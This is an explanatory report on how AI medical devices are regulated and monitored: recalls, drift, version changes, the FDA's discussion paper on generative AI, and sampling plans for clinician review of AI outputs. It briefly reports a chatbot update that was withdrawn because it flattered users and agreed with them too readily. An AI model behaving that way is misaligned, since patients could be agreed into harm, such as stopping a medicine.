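In an FDA recall, a company may take a product out of use or correct it without removing it, for example with a software patch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, and 79 of the events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

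Many of the devices were new when the team counted recalls, so they could have had only early ones, which might exaggerate the share of recalls in the first year. The team's survival estimates allow for this and still suggest that recalls cluster early. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two in five of the first recalls in that period came in the first year.

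Recalls are an ambiguous measure of how well AI works. The team counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault could count several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, but 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with a model's accuracy.

A recall also happens only if somebody notices a problem and acts on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Companies with more units in use may also hear about more faults, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This is consistent with weak testing letting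 faults through, though a cross-sectional study cannot prove it.

The faults that matter most for AI may never lead to a recall. Drift is usually gradual, and *AEGIS*, an article on monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's adverse event database does not capture gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. Lee's team also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls.

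### The same software in a new place

Testing a model on local patients can uncover failures. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that more than half of US hospitals deployed it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients and found that it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The FDA had not reviewed the model, so this was a failure of uncertified software. Epic has since revised the model.

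Cleared products seem to lose less accuracy in use, at least for some tasks. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* combines 45 studies of software that detects bleeding inside the skull. The software's sensitivity was 7% to 8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark images. Commercial systems still detected about 90% of bleeds across the studies.

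Under a World Health Organization (WHO) recommendation, tuberculosis screening programmes may use certain software products in place of a human reader. The software scores each chest X-ray, and people whose score is above a threshold have their sputum tested for the bacteria. Nobody has to sign off the score. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the products perform at a fixed threshold. At one setting, a product called qXR had a specificity of 87% among South Africans who had never had tuberculosis and 37% among those who had, because old scars look like active disease. In a hospital in Lima, where many patients had other lung conditions, qXR still had a sensitivity of about 91% but a specificity of only 32% to 44%.

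Software can work well in different countries if someone adjusts it. In a study of people with symptoms in five countries, another product, CAD4TB, reached a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, with a threshold the researchers chose using that same group's results. The WHO therefore advises programmes to set thresholds locally and keep monitoring them. If a programme copies a threshold from another country, that setting is untested on its own patients, even though the product is certified.

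### The same threshold in a new version

The threshold can also become wrong when the maker updates the software. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a Korean product on X-rays of 2,708 people from screening events in Ho Chi Minh City, all of whom had also had a sputum test. *CAD4TB software updates* compares three versions of CAD4TB in the same way.

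| Version | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit 3.1 | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| Lunit 3.9 | 0.217 (unchanged) | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| Lunit 3.9 | 0.480 (reset) | 90.4% | 43.2% |
| CAD4TB 5 | 40 | 79.8% | 57.4% |
| CAD4TB 6 | 40 (unchanged) | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| CAD4TB 7 | 40 (unchanged) | 66.7% | 84.6% |

The newer versions were no worse at telling sick people from healthy ones. Lunit's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, and CAD4TB's rose from 0.78 to 0.80 across its three versions. But the scoring scale changed. Lunit's median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, so a threshold that used to pick out the suspicious X-rays now picked out most X-rays.

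A programme in Ho Chi Minh City that installed the new Lunit version without changing the threshold would have found 17 more cases among these 2,708 people, but it would have needed 570 more sputum tests. The extra tests might overwhelm a small laboratory, but testing too many people is safer than missing cases. A programme that kept a threshold of 40 when it moved from version 6 to version 7 of CAD4TB would have missed one case in three instead of one in nine.

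The percentages would differ in ordinary screening, because most people in Codlin's sample had an X-ray that a radiologist thought suspicious. The shift in the scores matters more generally, because a maker that tests an update only by its AUC can truthfully report an improvement and still leave its customers worse off. The FDA's example of an intensive care alarm avoids this by setting targets for sensitivity and false alarms, which depend on the threshold. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (2022) found that new versions of CAD4TB and qXR outperformed the old ones, but still advised evaluating each version as if it were a new product.

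### Unchanged software over time

Researchers know less about drift in unchanged software, partly because few hospitals measure it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a September 2026 study, describes radiology AI monitoring as often manual, reactive, ad hoc and dependent on informal user feedback. Even with good records, a hospital may need months to detect a fault.

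The US Veterans Health Administration has enough patients to avoid that problem. Its Care Assessment Needs score estimates each veteran's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The score is an in-house tool, not a certified device, but the study of it is unusually large. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. They found no significant drift before the Covid-19 pandemic, but the score then became less reliable. Among the tenth of veterans it ranked as most at risk, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days at the start of the period and 14.3% at the end.

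Most of that fall happened because hospital admissions and deaths became less common among veterans overall, not because the formula got worse at ranking people. Over the same period, the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. That change alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 15%. The tenth of veterans with the highest scores included about 48% of those who went into hospital or died, in both the first year and the last.

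Whatever the cause of the drift, an office that uses the score to decide who needs extra care will find that more of the people on its list don't need it. The cause does matter when deciding how to respond. Retraining can repair a model that no longer fits its patients, but data from a year in which people stay away from hospitals may not be suitable for retraining.

The often-quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time gives a much bleaker impression. It comes from a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the figure does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade, and treats decline as a risk to monitor, not as inevitable.

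### Devices that work without a signature

In tuberculosis screening, a laboratory test follows a positive score, so the software does not make the diagnosis. LumineticsCore does diagnose a disease, diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. When the FDA authorized it in April 2018, under the name IDx-DR, it was the first AI device allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the software's results, which partly makes up for the lack of a clinician's signature.

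In the trial behind the authorization, Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, the setting where clinics would use the device. A separate reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. In the 819 people whose results the team could analyse, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

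So the software misses about one case in eight. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen without it, because many people with diabetes never have the yearly eye exam that doctors recommend. In 2024 Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the software's test at their diabetes clinic completed it within six months, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor instead went. Of the patients the software referred, 64% then saw a specialist.

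Suppose 100 people in such a clinic have the disease. If 22% of them see an eye doctor who never makes a mistake, the clinic finds 22 cases. If all 100 take the software's test, it finds about 87 cases, and about 56 of those people go on to a specialist. The example assumes that the software is as accurate in young people as in the adults in the first trial, but the FDA authorized it only for people aged 22 and over. Wolf's trial also counted examinations and did not measure whether anyone kept their sight.

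ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays that a radiologist would otherwise have read, so the case for using it depends on its accuracy and the time it saves. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, found published sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67% for software that its developers or testers had tuned to report alone. Oxipit (2022) said in a press release that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 10,000 X-rays from Finnish primary care, and missed no critical finding. These results come from X-rays that radiologists had also read, not from patients whose reports went out without a radiologist's review.

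Such figures are hard to compare because radiologists have no standard definition of a normal X-ray. One group may count a healed rib fracture as normal and another may not, which changes both the sensitivity and how much work the software saves. Some patients with a normal X-ray may still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

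Hospitals have not always let software work alone after it was approved to do so. The Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken began a pilot of ChestLink in 2025. According to Oxipit, the software was planned to draft reports on normal X-rays for radiologists and might later work alone. In the United Kingdom, it is illegal for software to report alone because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report. The public may not be ready either. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and 5% supported autonomous AI.

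Regulators are nevertheless extending the approach to cancer screening. In September 2026 the company Vara received a CE certificate to report normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries without a radiologist's direct review (Blake 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). The Swedish trial does not show whether this is safe, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

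## Generative models and updates made by a supplier

Testers can count ChestLink's mistakes because it decides only whether it can report an X-ray as normal. A chatbot that discusses symptoms with patients can receive any message and reply with any text, so it is harder to certify and supervise.

Regulators usually test software on a sample of cases that resembles its future work. But twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they are pregnant or take a blood thinner, can combine in more than a million ways, and patients describe these facts in their own words. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

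Reviewing each output is difficult too. A clinician can compare the software's outline of a bladder with the scan, but to check a drafted reply to a patient, a doctor may have to reread the medical record and notice what the draft leaves out. The doctors in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If the chatbot talks to patients directly, nobody reads its replies first, and its worst mistake may be failing to ask a question.

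Many generative AI products run on another company's foundation model. A maker may test its chatbot in March, and the supplier may then replace the model in June.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change to how it regulates devices, and leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away, since key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar paper in 2019.

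The FDA would judge the risk of each function on two scales. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes its four levels: giving information, giving information that directs someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other scale is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Examples from the paper, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), show that the two are separate:

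| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software only advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| The software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge an output by what it does rather than how it is worded, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less of an instruction. A conversation can begin with general information and end with advice to change a dose, so the agency is considering testing whole conversations. It may treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency department would count as a harm.

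Covington notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require. The FDA also does not explain how the combinations relate to the existing low, moderate and high-risk device classes. A maker could therefore rate its chatbot on both scales and still not know what to submit.

### Examining a device like a doctor

Before sale, the FDA would have makers test the finished device in two stages. The first, benchmarking, is a large set of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, lists ten elements, from which each maker would use those that suit its product. They include:

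- recognizing an emergency as a conversation unfolds
- staying within the device's role when a user tries to manipulate it, without refusing reasonable requests
- admitting uncertainty
- calculating doses from a patient's weight or kidney function
- giving consistent answers when the tester repeats or rewords a question
- stopping for a person's approval before an action that nobody can undo

The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The judges would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer, even if the judges were language models. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that outside organizations might maintain the test cases. Shared test cases would let the FDA compare products directly, but a leak would make every maker's score less reliable.

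The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the device works alongside a clinic's staff, but its outputs stay hidden from them.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
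5. A prospective study follows patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study. For a chatbot, though, tests that use stored conversations or actors leave out much of what matters. A stored conversation contains only the patient's answers to a nurse's questions, so it cannot show what the patient would have told the chatbot. Actors can answer new questions, but the maker chooses which illnesses they play.

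Setting a pass mark is hard when a question has no single right answer. The FDA raises the possibility of comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a device that only matched it could be a poor substitute for a good specialist, though it might still help someone who would otherwise see nobody. DHInsights adds that the comparison leaves it unclear who is liable when a patient is harmed by an answer that an average doctor might also have given.

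Makers normally derive their pass marks from written requirements for what a device must do. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz points out that the FDA does not explain how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing.

### What an examination can predict

Innolitics names three sources for the comparison with doctors: Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026); Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026); and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). The FDA summarizes two recent studies as arguing that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device rules. These proposals would regulate it through something like a medical career, with training, a licensing examination, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting. *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare*, a 2024 opinion article in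 *Harvard Business Review*, also argued that the FDA's usual approach would not work because it requires proof of safety and effectiveness for very specific purposes.

Medical boards face a problem similar to the FDA's. They cannot test a new doctor on every patient the doctor will meet, so they test a sample of knowledge and then rely on years of supervised work. Supporters of licensing argue that if this is good enough for people whose work is open-ended, it could be good enough for software.

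An examination predicts a person's conduct better than a model's. A student who can adjust a dose for kidney disease will almost certainly recognize the same problem when a patient describes it in plain words, whereas a model may answer one version correctly and fail the other. A model may also have seen the examination questions during training. Its supplier may change it after it passes, and unlike a doctor, it has no licence to lose. A model's blind spot also affects patients at every hospital that uses it, rather than one doctor's patients.

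Unlike a human candidate, software can answer 10,000 questions overnight and do so again after every update. The FDA's repeated and reworded questions would also expose some of the inconsistency. So the objection is stronger against an examination used alone than against one followed by supervised practice. But supervised practice depends on clinicians noticing the model's mistakes, which they often miss.

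The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because the word suggests a general, human-like ability. The comments recommend that makers test each task the device will perform and report where it fails. For example, a chatbot that gives sound advice about insulin may still assess chest pain poorly.

The supporters of Harrison.ai's petition also compared AI to doctors, but they wanted experienced makers to skip some reviews. Under the FDA's idea, every device would undergo the examination. In the United States, the states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

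### Less evidence before sale and more after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, but recognizes that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

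Innolitics strongly favours trading study before sale for monitoring afterwards, and would probably gain business from it. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the device and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything. Monitoring covers the version in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

A shorter study exposes patients to errors that a longer one might have found. The maker may never hear of some of them, for example if a chatbot tells someone with early heart disease not to worry and another hospital treats that person months later. Accepting the risk of such errors is easier to defend for advice about poison ivy, where mistakes show within days and do little damage.

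Lenz points out that the FDA has offered something similar before. Under its guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of devices, the agency may authorize one despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if data will be collected after sale. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring it now has in mind.

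At the FDA's advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen argued for more scrutiny before sale. According to the FDA's summary, he wanted the agency to presume that some generative devices belong in the highest-risk class, or to create new, stricter routes to market for them.

### When the supplier changes the model

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA expects that a generative device may change because the maker updates it, the model keeps evolving, or the supplier updates the foundation model. The FDA is considering options for handling these changes that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to advance authorization from the agency. It also asks how makers should detect a supplier's changes.

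The best-known measurements of such changes are from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version was right 84% of the time when asked whether numbers were prime, and the June version was right 51% of the time. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A human reader would hardly have noticed the marks, but they would have broken any product that ran the code automatically. The June version did better on some other tasks. Both versions are long out of date, but suppliers still replace their models, and a medical product that reads a dose out of a model's text could fail in the same way.

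A supplier's own tests can miss an important change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said its standard tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A health chatbot with the same fault might agree with a patient who wanted to stop taking a medicine.

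The device maker therefore has to run its own tests. In 2024 Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the maker would get about 18 a year and face the same trade-off as a hospital that checks its software every month.

The maker should also compare the two versions case by case. An update that corrects 60 of 1,000 test answers and introduces errors in 60 others leaves the total score unchanged, even if several of the new errors are in heart attack cases.

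### Fixed versions and advance notice

A maker can avoid unexpected changes by pinning the foundation model. Its product then requests one dated version, which the supplier's newer releases do not replace automatically. A maker that had pinned GPT-4o would not have received the April 2025 update, and could have tested it before deciding to skip it.

Even when a model is pinned, the supplier may change the filters that screen messages before or after the model handles them, and the maker may change its own instructions to the model or the documents the model draws on. A pinned model's medical knowledge also goes out of date. The FDA's proposed tests would count false confidence in outdated information as a safety failure, so a product whose model was never updated could eventually fail them.

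Suppliers also switch off old versions. Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice and the FDA regards the replacement as a significant change. The maker then needs a new 510(k) clearance, which took 151 days for the median AI device in 2024. Even if the maker had finished its testing and applied on the day of the notice, clearance at that pace would come about three months after the old model was switched off. The maker would have to withdraw the product in the meantime or break the law.

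A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could close the gap, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA recognizes makers may find changes to generative devices hard to describe in advance. The maker could instead specify how it would test a replacement model, which would have to match the original device on the same benchmarks, with stricter limits for emergencies. The FDA would then know what the new model must do, but faults that the benchmarks do not cover could still get through.

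Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts with suppliers for terms on versions, notice of updates, audits and what happens after an incident. A contract that kept the old version running for a year would give the maker in the example time to test the new one and obtain clearance. Small device makers may have little power to demand this from a large AI company. They could instead run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no supplier can change it, but they would have to maintain and secure it themselves.

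The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information about the model. This could include the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments about updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. Having a file would not mean that the model was approved for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

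Such a file would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device maker, which might never see its contents. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Innolitics thinks developers could use disclosure to attract medical customers. Even so, a commitment in a confidential file is less useful to a maker than a contract it can enforce.

### Competing advice to the FDA

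The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) notes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Provider groups want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Supplier updates strengthen their case, since a doctor who signs a drafted reply has no way of knowing whether the supplier has changed the model that wrote it. But the device maker may not know either, unless its contract requires the supplier to tell it.

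The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supports judging risk on two scales but wants clearer criteria for placing a device on each. Without them, two companies might describe similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage makers to design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risks. It objects to presuming that software for patients is riskier. A tool that collects questions for a patient's next appointment, for instance, is much less dangerous than one that recommends changing a medicine today.

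Some of these disagreements predate the paper. After the 2024 meeting, the industry group AdvaMed told the FDA that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new or updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### UpDoc and the use of fixed rules

Makers can also limit what the generative model decides. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared software from UpDoc through the 510(k) route. According to Innolitics, the language model talks to the patient, a fixed protocol determines what happens next, and a clinician supervises.

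In a diabetes programme, for example, software built this way could ask patients in ordinary language about their morning blood sugar. A fixed table approved by the patient's doctor would then set the insulin dose, and testers could check every row of it. The supplier could replace the language model without altering the table, but a new model could still cause a wrong dose. If it recorded a blood sugar of 150 as 250, the table would give the dose for 250. The software could catch many such errors by repeating the number and asking the patient to confirm it.

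The sources disagree about whether any generative device has reached the US market. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of one in June 2026, six months after UpDoc's clearance, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. They may have excluded UpDoc because fixed rules make its medical decisions, or they may have missed it.

UpDoc's software can now serve as a predicate for similar products. A maker whose language model chose the dose would find it harder to claim equivalence, because no one could check the model's choices row by row.

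## Moving from reviewing every output to reviewing a sample

Where nobody can check a model's choices in advance, people can still review its outputs, and review fewer as evidence builds up that they are right. Factories have had a precise rule for this since 1943, when Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. Utah is trying a similar approach with software that renews prescriptions, and an English law firm has planned one for the legal documents its AI system writes.

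### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A Bell Labs paper, *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), sets out the steps of Dodge's plan, which statisticians call CSP-1:

1. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row have no defect.
2. The inspector then checks only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
3. On finding a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

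The inspector also repairs or replaces each defective item found. Hryniewicz explains in *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes* that the aim is to keep the share of defective items low among those that leave the line.

Suppose a hospital applies the plan to an AI tool that drafts X-ray reports. If a share *p* of the drafts are wrong, and the radiologist catches every error in the drafts they review, the long-run averages are

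share reviewed = *f* ÷ [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ]

error rate after review = *p* × (1 − share reviewed)

The term (1 − *p*)ⁱ is the chance that the next *i* drafts are all correct. If that chance is small, the radiologist rarely sees *i* correct drafts in a row and so reviews nearly every draft.

The hospital sets *i* at 250 and *f* at 5%:

| Drafts that are wrong | Errors the radiologist catches on review | Share of drafts reviewed | Reports that go out wrong |
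|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | All | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | All | 39% | 0.6% |
| 2% | All | 89% | 0.2% |
| 2% | Half | 39% | 1.6% |

If the reviewer catches every error in the drafts they check, at most about 0.6% of reports go out wrong. That maximum occurs when 1% of drafts are wrong. The share is lower with a better tool because it makes fewer errors, and with a worse one because its errors trigger so much review that few get through. The hospital doesn't need to know the tool's error rate in advance, because the amount of review adjusts to it.

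The last row shows what happens when the reviewer misses errors, as reviewers in experiments usually do. A radiologist who catches a share *c* of the errors goes back to full review less often, so *cp* replaces *p* in the first formula, and

error rate after review = *p* × (1 − *c* × share reviewed)

If the radiologist catches only half of the errors, a tool that is wrong 2% of the time gets only as much review as a tool that is wrong 1% of the time would get from a radiologist who catches them all. There is also no longer a ceiling on the share of drafts that go out wrong. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the radiologist reviews practically all of them and 5% still go out wrong.

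A reviewer who objects too readily causes the opposite problem. If a radiologist wrongly rejects 1% of the drafts from a flawless tool, they would have to review 39% of its drafts under the plan, for no benefit. A hospital can measure both tendencies by mixing in some drafts with known errors and some that a panel has already confirmed as correct.

### Errors that come in clusters

Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant chance of a defect, with each item's condition independent of the others. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still limits the average error rate without this assumption, but the limit is different.

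The limit can be much higher if the process is not in statistical control. In the worst case, the process produces perfect work during full review and only errors during sampling. With the hospital's settings, the radiologist would review 250 correct drafts and then, on average, let 19 wrong ones through before catching one. That is 19 errors in every 270 drafts, or 7%, compared with 0.6% for a process in control.

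An AI tool could come close to this by accident if its maker released a bad version just after the radiologist had completed a clean run.

Errors can also cluster by patient. Suppose the tool is always wrong about a condition that 1 patient in 500 has, and right about everything else. About 10,000 drafts will go by before the radiologist's sample includes a case, and by then about 19 other patients with the condition will have received a wrong report. The radiologist then returns to full review, but only of later drafts. Unless somebody looks for the cause, the radiologist will probably complete another clean run of 250 and go back to sampling with the fault still there.

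### Restarting full review after an update

A clean run of 250 drafts is evidence about the version that wrote them. If the maker replaces a version that is wrong 0.2% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, and the radiologist still samples 5% of drafts, the radiologist will find the first error after about 1,000 drafts on average, by which time about 19 wrong reports will have gone out. If the radiologist catches only half the errors in the sampled drafts, those figures rise to about 2,000 drafts and 39 wrong reports.

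If the update restarts full review, a reviewer who misses nothing will find and correct the first error after about 50 drafts. At that error rate, runs of 250 drafts without an error are so rare that the radiologist will keep reviewing almost every draft until the maker fixes the tool.

Restarting adds the most work per draft when there are few drafts. The table is based on the assumption that the maker releases a new version every month and that 0.2% of drafts are wrong in every version.

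| Drafts per month | Share reviewed if each update restarts full review |
|---|---|
| 500 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 23% |
| 20,000 | 9% |

Without the restarts, all three hospitals would review about 8%. The long-run formula leaves out this extra reviewing because it averages over an endless run. Mayureesawan found in simulations that the formula was a very good approximation for runs of 2,000 items or more, but with a clean run as long as 250 and so few errors, it is still far off at 2,000 items.

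A small hospital can reduce the amount of reviewing in several ways. It can take updates quarterly instead of monthly. The maker can compare the old and new versions on stored X-rays, so that radiologists judge only the cases where the two disagree. Several hospitals can also count their drafts towards one shared run of 250, although pooling can hide a fault at a single site. All of these options require the hospital to know that the model has changed, and it may not know if the supplier of a foundation model made the change.

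### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions under a plan to phase out the doctor's review of each one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for a single company, and it did so for Doctronic. According to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* (2026), the chatbot asks patients about their medicine and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

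Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the state's licensing division and AI office, describes three phases of review for prescription renewals issued by AI software. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the software issues them. In phase three, doctors check a random sample. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the original numbers as 250 patients in phase one and 1,000 in phase two.

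The original requirement of 250 renewals was too low because the chatbot could renew 191 drugs, which would have averaged little more than one renewal per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can move to phase two, and the office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

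### The first five months

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the state published results for the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them:

- The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.
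- The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
- A second doctor looked at the cases in that 9%. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate.
- Doctors thought that 31% of the cases the software had passed to them did not need to come to them.

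The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

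Under Dodge's rule, Doctronic would have no realistic chance of leaving full review. If doctors question 9% of renewals, the chance that they accept 250 in a row is less than one in ten billion. If they question only 3%, it is about one in 2,000. But the software isn't always wrong when a doctor disagrees with it. In a presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, Utah officials said that the doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. A rule that treats every disagreement as a defect could therefore keep a good system under full review indefinitely.

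Utah therefore sets a minimum rate of agreement. Legion Health, which has a similar arrangement for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, must exceed 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out, and agreement must exceed 99% before the company moves to monthly random sampling. Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard, even counting the second opinions.

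A minimum agreement rate over a fixed number of cases is easier to meet by luck than a requirement of no disagreements over the same number. If doctors would disagree with 3% of Legion's renewals in the long run, the company still has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage. It has almost no chance of passing the second, but by then the prescriptions have reached the pharmacy.

### What would bring back full review

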